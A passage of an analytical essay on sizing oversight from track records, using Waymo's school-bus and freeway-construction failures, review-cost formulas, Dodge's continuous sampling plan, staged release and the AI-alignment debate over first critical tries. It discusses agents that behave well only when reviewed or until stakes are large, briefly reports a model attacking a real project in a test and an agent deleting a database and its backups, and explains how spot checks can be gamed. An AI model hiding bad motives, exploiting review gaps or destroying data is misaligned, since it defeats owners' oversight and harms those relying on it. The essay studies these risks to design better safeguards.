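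Another approach, which doesn't require mileage data, is to compare the types of crashes that happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal crash reports from all driverless operators with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead. Jang also found that the driverless car was empty in 52% of driverless crashes. The absence of occupants to injure accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often they hurt someone.

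Subtracting 42% from Waymo's reduction would be a mistake, because Jang measured how often a crash causes injury once it has happened. On the general point, Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell by 82% too. This is a good answer, and it leaves little doubt that Waymo has injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on ordinary streets in the cities it serves.

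### School buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the news and opened an investigation. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that, with Waymo driving about two million miles a week, similar incidents had very likely happened before.

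Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, so a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

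That explanation probably doesn't cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six violations since May, and the August release can't have caused any that happened before it. The recall describes cars that stop and then proceed, but Koopman writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years and is one of Waymo's most persistent critics.

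After the fix, Waymo said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district recorded another violation on 1 December, the 20th of the school year, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 by mid-January. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that Waymo had refused the district's request to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses, and that it pointed to its overall safety record when asked about the federal investigation.

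A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes how a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

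The software had handled this bus correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. People overseeing the software make mistakes too, and an assistant who sees a street through a car's cameras may make some that a driver on the spot would not. This failure also needs a different remedy from the failure that led to the recall.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

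Neither statement gives a failure rate. The August release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. The period since the fix is much longer, with more cars on the road, so most incidents could have come after it even if each encounter had become safer. The later incidents do show that the fix didn't end the problem. Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a car normally gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it.

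### The missing number of encounters

To calculate a violation rate, we need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met. The closest public estimate comes from Waymo's safety chief, who said the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, as quoted by Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Those encounters could include buses that were moving or had their lights off. The number of incidents is also uncertain because NHTSA marked its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

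The estimated failure rate depends heavily on which encounters count and how many violations the cameras caught. By the end of January, Austin had recorded 24 violations and Atlanta nine, for a total of 33. If "thousands" means 3,000 encounters a week, the cars had 60,000 encounters over twenty weeks of school and failed roughly once in 1,800, which might be better than human drivers manage. But if only a tenth of those encounters involved a stopped bus with its signals on, and cameras caught only a third of the violations, the cars failed about once in 60, which would be alarming.

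Koopman tried to get around the problem by comparing violations per car. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars, compared with his rough estimate of one for every 100 human-driven cars. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. NHTSA's estimates of two million miles a week and 2,000 cars imply about 1,000 miles per car per week, at least four times what a typical private car covers. Per mile, the gap would shrink from twelvefold to about threefold. A threefold gap would still count against Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers, but the inputs are too rough for a firm conclusion.

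Raw counts can also mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reported that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California so far that year. But Waymo has by far the largest fleet, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year while its crash rate per mile was falling. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that incident counts depend on how much a system is used and how difficult that use is, as well as on how the system behaves. Waymo itself insists on rates per mile for crashes, and it could settle much of the argument about school buses by publishing an equivalent rate for incidents involving them.

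### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, first in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to EVMagz, Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann said before the launch that critical events happen less often on freeways, which makes it harder to expose the system to them. Waymo tried to make up for this with simulations and closed-course trials.

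NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the failures that followed. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

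Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles for an update meant to improve recognition of construction zones and slow a car down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

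Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The 16 incursions into construction zones happened on only four days, which gives that description some support but doesn't help Waymo much. Every car runs the same software, so if one car mishandles a layout of cones, the next probably will too. For estimating a failure rate, the 16 incursions are therefore closer to four independent failures than to 16. The shared software also increases the danger to workers behind the cones, because several cars may arrive in one night.

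### How both records can be true

None of these failures shows up in the 95% figure. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious crashes for its record up to the end of March. Three months later, after the incursions of April and May, the figure had risen slightly to 95%. The incursions could hardly have lowered it, because they injured nobody and the comparison leaves out freeways.

The comparison includes school buses, but they are too rare to affect it much. If one of the cars that passed a bus had seriously injured a child, Waymo's serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its reduction in those crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%. Parents in Austin would have learned something important about the cars from that injury, but almost nobody could have detected it from the average.

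A violation also need not cause a crash. A car can pass a stopped bus dozens of times before a child steps out in front of it, and Waymo says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing. Crashes can also happen without a violation. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under six, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. NHTSA is still investigating, but if Waymo is right, the crash is evidence of good driving.

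When Austin's schools complained, Waymo answered that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. The figure is relevant if the choice is between running Waymo's cars and not running them. If the cars had stayed off the road during school hours, some passengers would have ridden with human drivers, who hurt more people per mile. This makes the case for keeping the service running stronger than Koopman allows when he calls appeals to the overall record "ridiculous".

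Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, and that Waymo should have excluded stopped school buses from its operational design domain until it could handle them. He suggests, among other measures, avoiding bus routes at pick-up times, using published timetables of bus stops, and treating every stopped school bus as if its signals were on. These measures would have kept most of the overall safety benefit while removing most of the exposure to a known fault, so Waymo's excellent record at intersections is not a reason to reject them.

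Koopman's rule is hard to apply to every situation, because driving can be divided into situations in endless ways, and a system that saves many lives overall will still be worse than a careful driver in some of them. The rule is much easier to defend in cases like stopped school buses, where outsiders have identified the situation, the correct behaviour is simple, and a failure could kill a child.

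### RAND's mileage and changing software

It is mostly a coincidence that Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's benchmark of 275 million miles without a death. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. And RAND used the death rate for all American roads, including the freeways and country roads missing from Waymo's comparison.

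The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but Waymo's miles come from many software versions. Its cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school bus fault. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, in which the cars would have driven roughly 18 million miles at their pace then. Koopman concludes that miles driven on older versions are questionable evidence about the current one.

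Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking systems from several manufacturers, and that its own mileage has grown so fast that recent versions account for most of the total. Both points are fair for judging how much good Waymo has done so far. Waymo also says that it doesn't use the crash comparison to approve new releases, which go through a separate set of tests. After an update, a rider or regulator has to trust those tests, which missed the school bus fault.

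How well road data can test a single software version depends on the outcome being measured. Between March and June 2026, Waymo drove roughly four million miles a week. At that pace, one unchanged version would need about 16 months to cover RAND's 275 million miles, and Waymo updates its software far more often than that. But human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once in five million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would show that a version is no worse than they are. Waymo drives that far in less than four weeks. For school buses, 3,000 encounters without a violation would put the upper confidence bound on the violation rate at one in a thousand. If Waymo's "thousands" of weekly encounters are with stopped buses that have their signals on, it could test each release this way in about a week of term.

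### The freeway ban

California's ban left Waymo's service running on ordinary streets, with over half a million trips a week across all its markets. This fits the evidence well, because Waymo's record on ordinary streets is strong and the failures that prompted the ban happened on freeways. The 95% figure did not justify leaving the freeways open after those failures.

The DMV barred the cars from freeways, although the main problem was construction zones, which take up only a small part of them. A ban on entering construction zones would have achieved very little. The cars were already supposed to stay out, and one reason they didn't was that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. Freeways are on the map, so a car can avoid them without having to recognise anything difficult. Similarly, an office worried about fraud could forbid its AI agent to pay new suppliers,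 which only requires a list of existing ones, instead of relying on the agent to spot fraudulent invoices.

Suspending all freeway rides has drawbacks. Koopman, who welcomed the ban, points out in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that robotaxis need freeways for airport trips, a large part of the business. Riders will take longer routes or use human drivers, and some of those trips will be more dangerous. Nobody has published figures showing whether this added danger outweighs the danger to construction workers.

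The ban also means that the DMV, rather than Waymo, decides when the cars may return to freeways. Waymo had restricted its own freeway driving in April and again in May, and both times it resumed when it judged its changes good enough. Its cars entered construction zones again within a month of the first restart and a little over four months after the second. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo now has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. No regulator imposed anything similar for school buses. In November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at school hours, as Austin wanted, but didn't order it to stop.

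It is too early to tell whether the ban will lead to a better fix, and a lack of freeway incidents while the cars are off the freeways won't be evidence of one. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect the missing evidence while somebody can intervene. For those tests to count as evidence, Waymo would have to include many different construction zones and record what the car was about to do each time a specialist took over.

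## Setting the level of oversight from a track record

A specialist behind the wheel costs Waymo money on every mile, and a clerk who approves payments costs an office money on every payment. Review is worth its cost when it prevents larger losses on average, so an owner should review an action if:

failure rate × chance that the reviewer catches the failure × loss > cost of review

Rearranging gives the failure rate at which review just pays for itself:

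threshold = cost of review / (catch rate × loss)

For example, a company larger than the office might have an agent that writes to customers and pays suppliers, and reviewers who catch 80% of the failures they look at. A bad email costs the company $50, and checking a draft costs $2 in staff time. A payment to the wrong account loses $1 million, and checking a payment costs $20.

| | Email draft | Payment |
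|---|---|---|
| Threshold failure rate | 5% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Clean trials needed, by the rule of three | 60 | 120,000 |
| Clean trials needed, by Laplace's mean | 18 | about 40,000 |

Checking a payment costs ten times as much as checking a draft email, but the loss is 20,000 times as large, so the threshold is 2,000 times lower. The agent could build a good enough record to send emails without review in a day or two. At 1,000 of these payments a year, building a good enough record for payments would take 40 years by Laplace's mean and 120 by the rule of three.

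Under this rule, the company would drop review sooner if its reviewers were worse at catching bad payments. If they caught only 8%, the threshold would rise to 1 in 4,000, and review would end much sooner. This makes financial sense because ineffective review wastes money, but the company would do better to find out why its reviewers miss so much. Even good reviewers leave some risk. If one payment in a thousand is wrong, the expected loss is $1,000 per payment without review and $200 with it. A second reviewer who caught 80% of what the first one missed would save another $160 per payment at a cost of $20.

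### The mean or the upper bound

The choice between Laplace's mean and the upper bound hardly matters for drafts, where the 42 extra reviews cost $84, but for payments it makes a difference of 80,000 reviews.

An owner who wants the lowest expected loss should use the mean failure rate. Expected loss is proportional to the failure rate, so the mean already weights high rates by how likely they are. Using the upper bound would give them too much weight.

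But the mean depends on the assumed prior. The Jeffreys prior would cut the requirement from 40,000 payments to about 20,000, and nobody can show from the record which prior is right. Even under Laplace's assumption, there is a 37% chance after 40,000 clean payments that the true failure rate is still above the threshold. After 120,000, the chance is 5%. An unnecessary review wastes at most $20, while waiving review of an agent that gets one payment in a thousand wrong costs a net $780 per payment on average.

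The rule also leaves out the value of what reviewers learn about the agent. At the threshold, the losses that review prevents cover its cost on average, so the owner gets this information at no net cost. The owner therefore has a reason to continue reviewing somewhat past the threshold, whether they use the mean or the bound. The mean is good enough for drafts, but the bound is better for payments.

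### Losses that don't average out

Under the rule, a 1-in-40,000 chance of losing $1 million counts as a $25 cost. A bank that makes millions of payments can use this reasoning. But suppose a company makes 10,000 such payments a year, has $500,000 in reserve, and stops reviewing exactly at the threshold. It would have a 22% chance of at least one failure in the first year and a 71% chance within five years. One failure would bankrupt it, despite the $20 it saved on each of the other payments.

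The owner may not know how large a catastrophic loss would be. If the loss is $1 billion instead of $1 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 40 million and the rule of three requires 120 million clean trials. Experts can also badly misjudge the size of a disaster. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

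The rule also covers only two options, review and no review. If an action fails once in a thousand times, each failure would cost $1 billion, and the reviewer misses a fifth of failures, the expected loss with review is still $200,000 per action. It may be better not to let the agent take the action at all.

Reducing the loss is often easier than collecting the evidence. If the bank refuses any agent payment above $10,000, the threshold rises from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400, and the rule of three requires 1,200 clean payments instead of 120,000.

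### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Owners don't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. In 1943 Harold Dodge, one of the founders of statistical quality control, published a plan for factory production lines that moves between full review and spot checks. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it in two steps:

1. Review every item until i in a row are good.
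2. Then review only a random fraction f of items. As soon as a reviewed item turns out bad, go back to step 1.

If each item fails independently with probability p, and reviewers spot and correct every failure they look at, then in the long run:

share of items reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)

uncaught failures, as a share of all items = p × (1 − share reviewed)

Suppose the company applies this to its email drafts, with i = 100 and f = 5%:

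| Failure rate | Share of drafts reviewed | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.005% |

An agent that fails on 5% of drafts lets fewer bad emails through than one that fails on 1%, because it spends much more of its time under full review. At a 1% failure rate, each period of full review lasts about 170 drafts on average, and each period of spot checks about 2,000. At 5%, the agent rarely writes 100 good drafts in a row, so full review lasts about 3,400 drafts and spot checks only 400. Uncaught failures peak at a failure rate of about 1.5%, where the agent still reaches spot checks fairly often and makes more mistakes during them than an agent that fails on 1%.

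These figures are too favourable if reviewers miss bad drafts. If reviewers catch only 80% of them, an agent that fails on 5% of drafts will send emails of which about 2% are bad, instead of 0.5%, because reviewers overlook some failures and also return to spot checks too soon.

The plan is a kind of insurance, so the owner doesn't have to know the failure rate in advance. With perfect reviewers and a 1% failure rate, it costs about 19 cents more per draft than no review. If the failure rate is really 10%, it saves $3 per draft.

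Dodge assumed a stable failure rate. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan limits uncaught failures even without this assumption, but the limit is higher. For i = 100 and f = 5%, it rises from 1.5% to 15.8%. The worst case is an agent that is perfect under full review and fails every time under spot checks. It completes 100 good drafts, then sends an average of 19 bad ones before a reviewer picks one, so on average 19 of every 120 drafts are uncaught failures. Hryniewicz cites a description of this case as the work of an all-knowing "evil demon" and notes that critics find it hardly realistic. It is a little more realistic for an AI agent, because staff may send it harder work once they stop checking every draft, and a model that could detect when it was being reviewed might behave differently.

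The plan is unsuitable for catastrophes because too many failures get through before reviewers catch one. During spot checks, reviewers have a 5% chance of picking each failure, so an average of 19 get through before one brings back full review, whatever the failure rate. Nineteen bad emails cost the company $950, while 19 bad payments cost it $19 million. Even if reviewers checked half of the payments, an average of one failure would get through before they found one.

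The owner can choose f based on how quickly reviewers must notice a change for the worse. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, reviewers who check 5% of drafts have a 95% chance of catching a failure within about 600 drafts, or within about 150 if they check 20%.

Later statisticians adjusted the plan. One version tolerates a single failure and returns to full review only if another follows soon after, which avoids constant switching. Another lowers the sampling rate in steps as the good record grows. A third divides items into batches and checks one from each. If that one is bad, reviewers check the rest. The company could use this for emails by holding them in groups of twenty before sending. In a stricter version, each failure during full review increases the number of good items required to end it. With i = 100, an agent that fails on 1% of items or more eventually stays under full review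 permanently.

### Staged release and the confidence horizon

For failures that should never happen, an owner can limit how much the agent does before the next decision. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast that limit can rise. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much more a system can operate while the chance of no accident stays above a chosen level, rather than a failure rate.

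The assessor starts with a stated confidence that the system will never fail in the relevant way and, as in other conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the worst about the rest. For a 95% chance of no accident, the horizon is a multiple of the clean record:

| Confidence before operation that the system never fails | Horizon, as a multiple of the clean record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.6 |
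| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

Suppose we start out 92% confident that the system won't cause an accident. In the worst case for the other 8%, the system had a 70% chance of getting through the record so far without an accident, and has an 83% chance of causing one over the next five times as much use. Multiplying 8%, 70% and 83%, then updating on the clean record, gives just under a 5% chance of an accident.

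A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five self-driving vehicles for a restricted site, such as a mine, run for two years without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. But if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months run out in about ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, they last about 15 months. In both cases, the horizon moves further out as the vehicles keep running without an accident.

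An owner who was 82% confident in an agent from the start could let it make 100 supervised payments, then unsupervised stages of 100, 200 and 400, with at least a 95% chance of no failure in each unsupervised stage. This depends mostly on the initial confidence, since an observer with no prior belief would give only even odds that a clean run will continue for as long again. The risk also adds up over the stages and could reach 18%, the owner's full initial doubt. For very large payments, 95% is a low standard. A 5% chance of losing $1 million over 100 payments averages $500 per payment, far more than the $20 that review costs.

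A single failure invalidates the calculation, because it refutes the belief that the system never fails. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when even one accident would be a strong warning. Complex machine-learned software will probably have some faults, so the assessor can instead start from confidence that its failure rate is low enough to add almost nothing to the risk over the next stage.

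A track record can also grow without covering more kinds of input. A self-driving fleet that has operated only in summer has no track record for winter, however many miles it has driven.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) addresses the uncertainty that remains after a company has done all the testing it can afford. Developers can resolve it only by putting cars on the road, but they can't yet show with high confidence that the cars are safe enough for that. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million miles of road data. There may be many such hazards, and together they could be common.

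Koopman and Wagner would allow the release if the expected level of safety is acceptable, even though the true level might not be. They would also require the developer to test as much as is practicable, follow sound engineering practice, respond to every incident, including near misses, and maintain a strong safety culture. They reject the excuse that later updates will fix any problems, and they would not let a developer release a car it suspects is too dangerous and wait for crashes to accumulate.

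The argument is sound where near misses are much more common than accidents and the company investigates them. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone gives its maker a chance to fix the fault. But Waymo's violations continued after its fix, so outsiders need some way to check that near misses lead to fixes that work. An AI agent may pay a fraudster without any such warning, unless the company also records the times when the agent nearly paid.

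### Can success with small stakes justify large ones?

Suppose the company has 100,000 clean email drafts from its agent, and a manager proposes skipping the decades of supervised payments, arguing that an agent this careful with emails will also be careful with money. AI alignment researchers have argued for years over a similar inference where the possible loss is human extinction.

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to retrain the system. New kinds of input are then a manageable problem. The system handles them badly for a while, its developers retrain it on the new data, and the total cost stays small. In mathematical terms, the aim is that after T decisions the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned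 system, is at most a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

Here ρ is the most one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Since √T grows more slowly than T, making four times as many decisions halves the average shortfall per decision. But the limit is useful only if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake. For 100 drafts at $50 each, ρ × k is $5,000. For 100 payments at $1 million each, it is $100 million, and the company might not survive long enough to benefit from the average.

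Mathematicians have proved limits of this form for simpler learning problems, and Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. He also warns that a series of small decisions can do great harm if people don't understand what is going wrong. Dodge's plan has the same weakness, because it responds only to failures that reviewers recognise.

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and handling catastrophes. This division counts against the manager's proposal. The company may have good drafts because it corrected the agent after each bad one, but bad payments would be too harmful for it to learn about payments the same way.

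*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the claim that developers must get a sufficiently powerful AI right on the first critical try, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. The essay points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since it might contain a deadly poison, but we drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from similar but less dangerous work. On this view, the important question is whether low-stakes experience with AI resembles the high-stakes case closely enough.

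One reason to doubt it is that an AI with bad motives might hide them while the stakes are low. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent would behave perfectly until it had a payment worth stealing. That agent and an honest one are equally likely to produce a clean draft, so by Bayes' theorem the chance is still 2% after 100,000 clean drafts. The expected loss on the first $1 million payment is $20,000, and more clean drafts would not reduce it.

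In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that people can learn a great deal from earlier attempts and still not learn enough to prevent failure. NASA had experience of previous space probes when it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked slowly during 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions.

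He also warns against relying on the ability to make corrections later. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another one. The PocketOS agent also removed a way to recover from its mistake when it deleted the latest backups along with the database.

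Critics reply that AI developers will get more useful practice than this suggests. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a commenter quotes Christiano's view that researchers can learn a lot about alignment through trial and error, and Sam Marks's argument that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise gives this reply some support, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real project openly enough for people to study the behaviour, and the attack did no damage. But researchers couldn't tell whether later models had improved or had recognised the test, so people may not be able to verify a fix even when the original failure was visible.

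Other commenters object that a task with only one attempt isn't necessarily hard. Germany, for example, had only one chance to invade France in 1940, and it succeeded. Another commenter suggests that an attempt is more of a "first" the less it resembles all earlier attempts combined. This framing helps because it replaces the yes-or-no question of whether an attempt is the first with the question of how much of it earlier attempts covered. Yudkowsky and most of his critics agree that low-stakes experience is worth something, but disagree about how much of it carries over to high-stakes attempts.

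For an ordinary company, the formula for replacing an old system with a new one gives a rough answer. Suppose the company is 95% confident that the agent is at least as reliable with payments as with drafts, and thinks it would fail on at most 10% of payments otherwise. After 100,000 clean drafts, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% doubt:

0.05 × 10% = 0.5%

At a failure rate of 0.5%, a $20 review pays for itself on payments above $5,000. Even if the agent never failed on a draft, the company could justify unreviewed payments of $1 million only if it were 99.975% confident that the agent's reliability carries over from drafts to payments, and no amount of experience with drafts could support that much confidence.

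The manager is therefore partly right. Success with small stakes can justify somewhat larger ones if there is a good argument that both require the same skills. The argument is strongest for plain mistakes, such as misreading a number, which don't depend on the amount. It is much weaker for fraud, because larger payments attract better fraudsters, and it fails for an agent that behaves well only until the prize is large enough.

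Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI's motives need to produce safe behaviour only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. This makes the task look more manageable, because an owner has some control over which inputs those are. Carlsmith's earlier essay similarly recommends working to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over the world, instead of relying on its good motives. A company can do the same on a small scale by never giving its agent access to more money than the company can afford to lose.

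### Permissions, audits and resets

The company should give permissions by stratum, so that a good record with drafts doesn't automatically unlock payments. With an 80% catch rate, its policy might look like this:

| Action | Loss | Cost of review | Clean trials needed | Review after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | $50 | $2 | 60 | Spot-check 5% |
| Edit that staff can undo | $500 | $5 | 240 | Spot-check 10% |
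| Payment up to $5,000, existing supplier | $5,000 | $20 | 600 | Spot-check 20% |
| Payment of $1 million | $1 million | $20 | 120,000 | Approve every one |

The trials have to come from the stratum the permission applies to and cover the range of inputs within it. The $5,000 from the earlier calculation is a reasonable cap for the first payments, but those payments should still be supervised, because the 95% and the 10% used to calculate it are guesses.

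The company needs a daily limit on total payments across all its agents, as well as a cap on each payment. An agent that falls for one fake invoice can pay a hundred of them in an hour, and if the agents run the same model, they will probably fall for the same trick. Carlsmith makes a related point about much larger dangers: if many AI systems all failed within a short time, they could do irreversible harm together without coordinating.

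Spot checks should continue for as long as the agent has the permission. Without them, the log may show no errors only because nobody is looking for them. Reviewers should choose items at random, so that they also find failures that look normal. Checking a payment after the money has gone is of limited use, so the company could hold each payment for a day. A reviewer who finds an error can then stop that payment and any others like it. The agent should not be able to change the limits, the log or the selection of items to check, because a fault in the agent could then disable the safeguards against it.

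An update to the model, its instructions or its tools should return every affected stratum to full review. For drafts, the 60 reviews cost only $120. For small payments, the 600 reviews cost $12,000 and may not be finished before the next update. If the company makes 150 such payments a month and its supplier replaces the model every three months, the agent will have made only 450 when the count starts again. The company could stay on one version for longer, or give the old record partial credit if it has good evidence that the new model is no worse. It could also lower the cap to $2,500, which halves the requirement to 300 payments and lets the agent finish its trial in two months.

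## How institutions and users have relaxed oversight in practice

Since 1985, aviation regulators have let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport as their engines build up a good record, and they can withdraw that permission. Users of AI agents have also been relaxing their oversight, but mostly by habit, and usually without knowing how many mistakes their reviews were catching.

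### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so the main danger of an engine failure over an ocean is that the other engine also fails before the plane can land. According to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice, US rules kept these aircraft within an hour's flying time of a suitable airport unless the regulator specifically authorised them to go farther. Airlines call flights beyond the one-hour limit ETOPS, for extended operations.

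The type of aircraft and engine has to qualify first, and then each airline. Under FAA's *Appendix K*, aircraft of that type must have accumulated at least 250,000 engine-hours worldwide. The FAA may accept fewer if the manufacturer has relevant experience from another aircraft, but a significant part of the record must come from the new one. The rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over the past 12 months, must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants:

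| Longest diversion to an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine stops during the longest diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | about 1 in 17,000 |
| Over 180 minutes (for example, 330) | 0.01 | about 1 in 18,000 |

The last column is the shutdown rate multiplied by the diversion time. A longer diversion gives the second engine more time to fail, but the stricter rates more than offset this.

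That calculation assumes the two engines fail independently, which is wrong if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) therefore limits maintenance on both engines at once. It also requires a check before departure and monitoring of oil consumption, which can reveal a problem before an engine stops.

At the highest rate allowed for 120-minute diversions, 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the minimum record of 250,000 hours would include about 12 shutdowns, enough to count. But the rule uses the observed rate, not an upper confidence bound, and after 12 shutdowns the 95% bound would be about 0.08. The longest diversions require a rate of 0.01, and even a minimum record with no shutdowns could not put the upper bound that low, since the rule of three gives 0.012. The record therefore supports the permission only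 in combination with what engineers know about the engine.

Manufacturers can even qualify a new aircraft for routes far from an airport before it has a service record. Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, measured at its speed on one engine, after extra design work and testing. In Bayesian terms, this work supplied a strong prior belief that the aircraft was reliable, which the airlines' early flights then tested.

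### How airlines can lose the permission

FAA's *Appendix P to Part 121* requires an airline to monitor its engines both to gain approval and to keep it. FAA rules for airlines also require it to report every unplanned shutdown and every diversion caused by a fault within 96 hours. It must also investigate the cause and take corrective action that the regulator accepts.

An airline must review its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors if its own 12-month engine shutdown rate rises above a limit. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for diversions up to 180 minutes, and 0.02 beyond that. The FAA can also amend the document that authorises the airline's flights, and it can do so immediately in an emergency.

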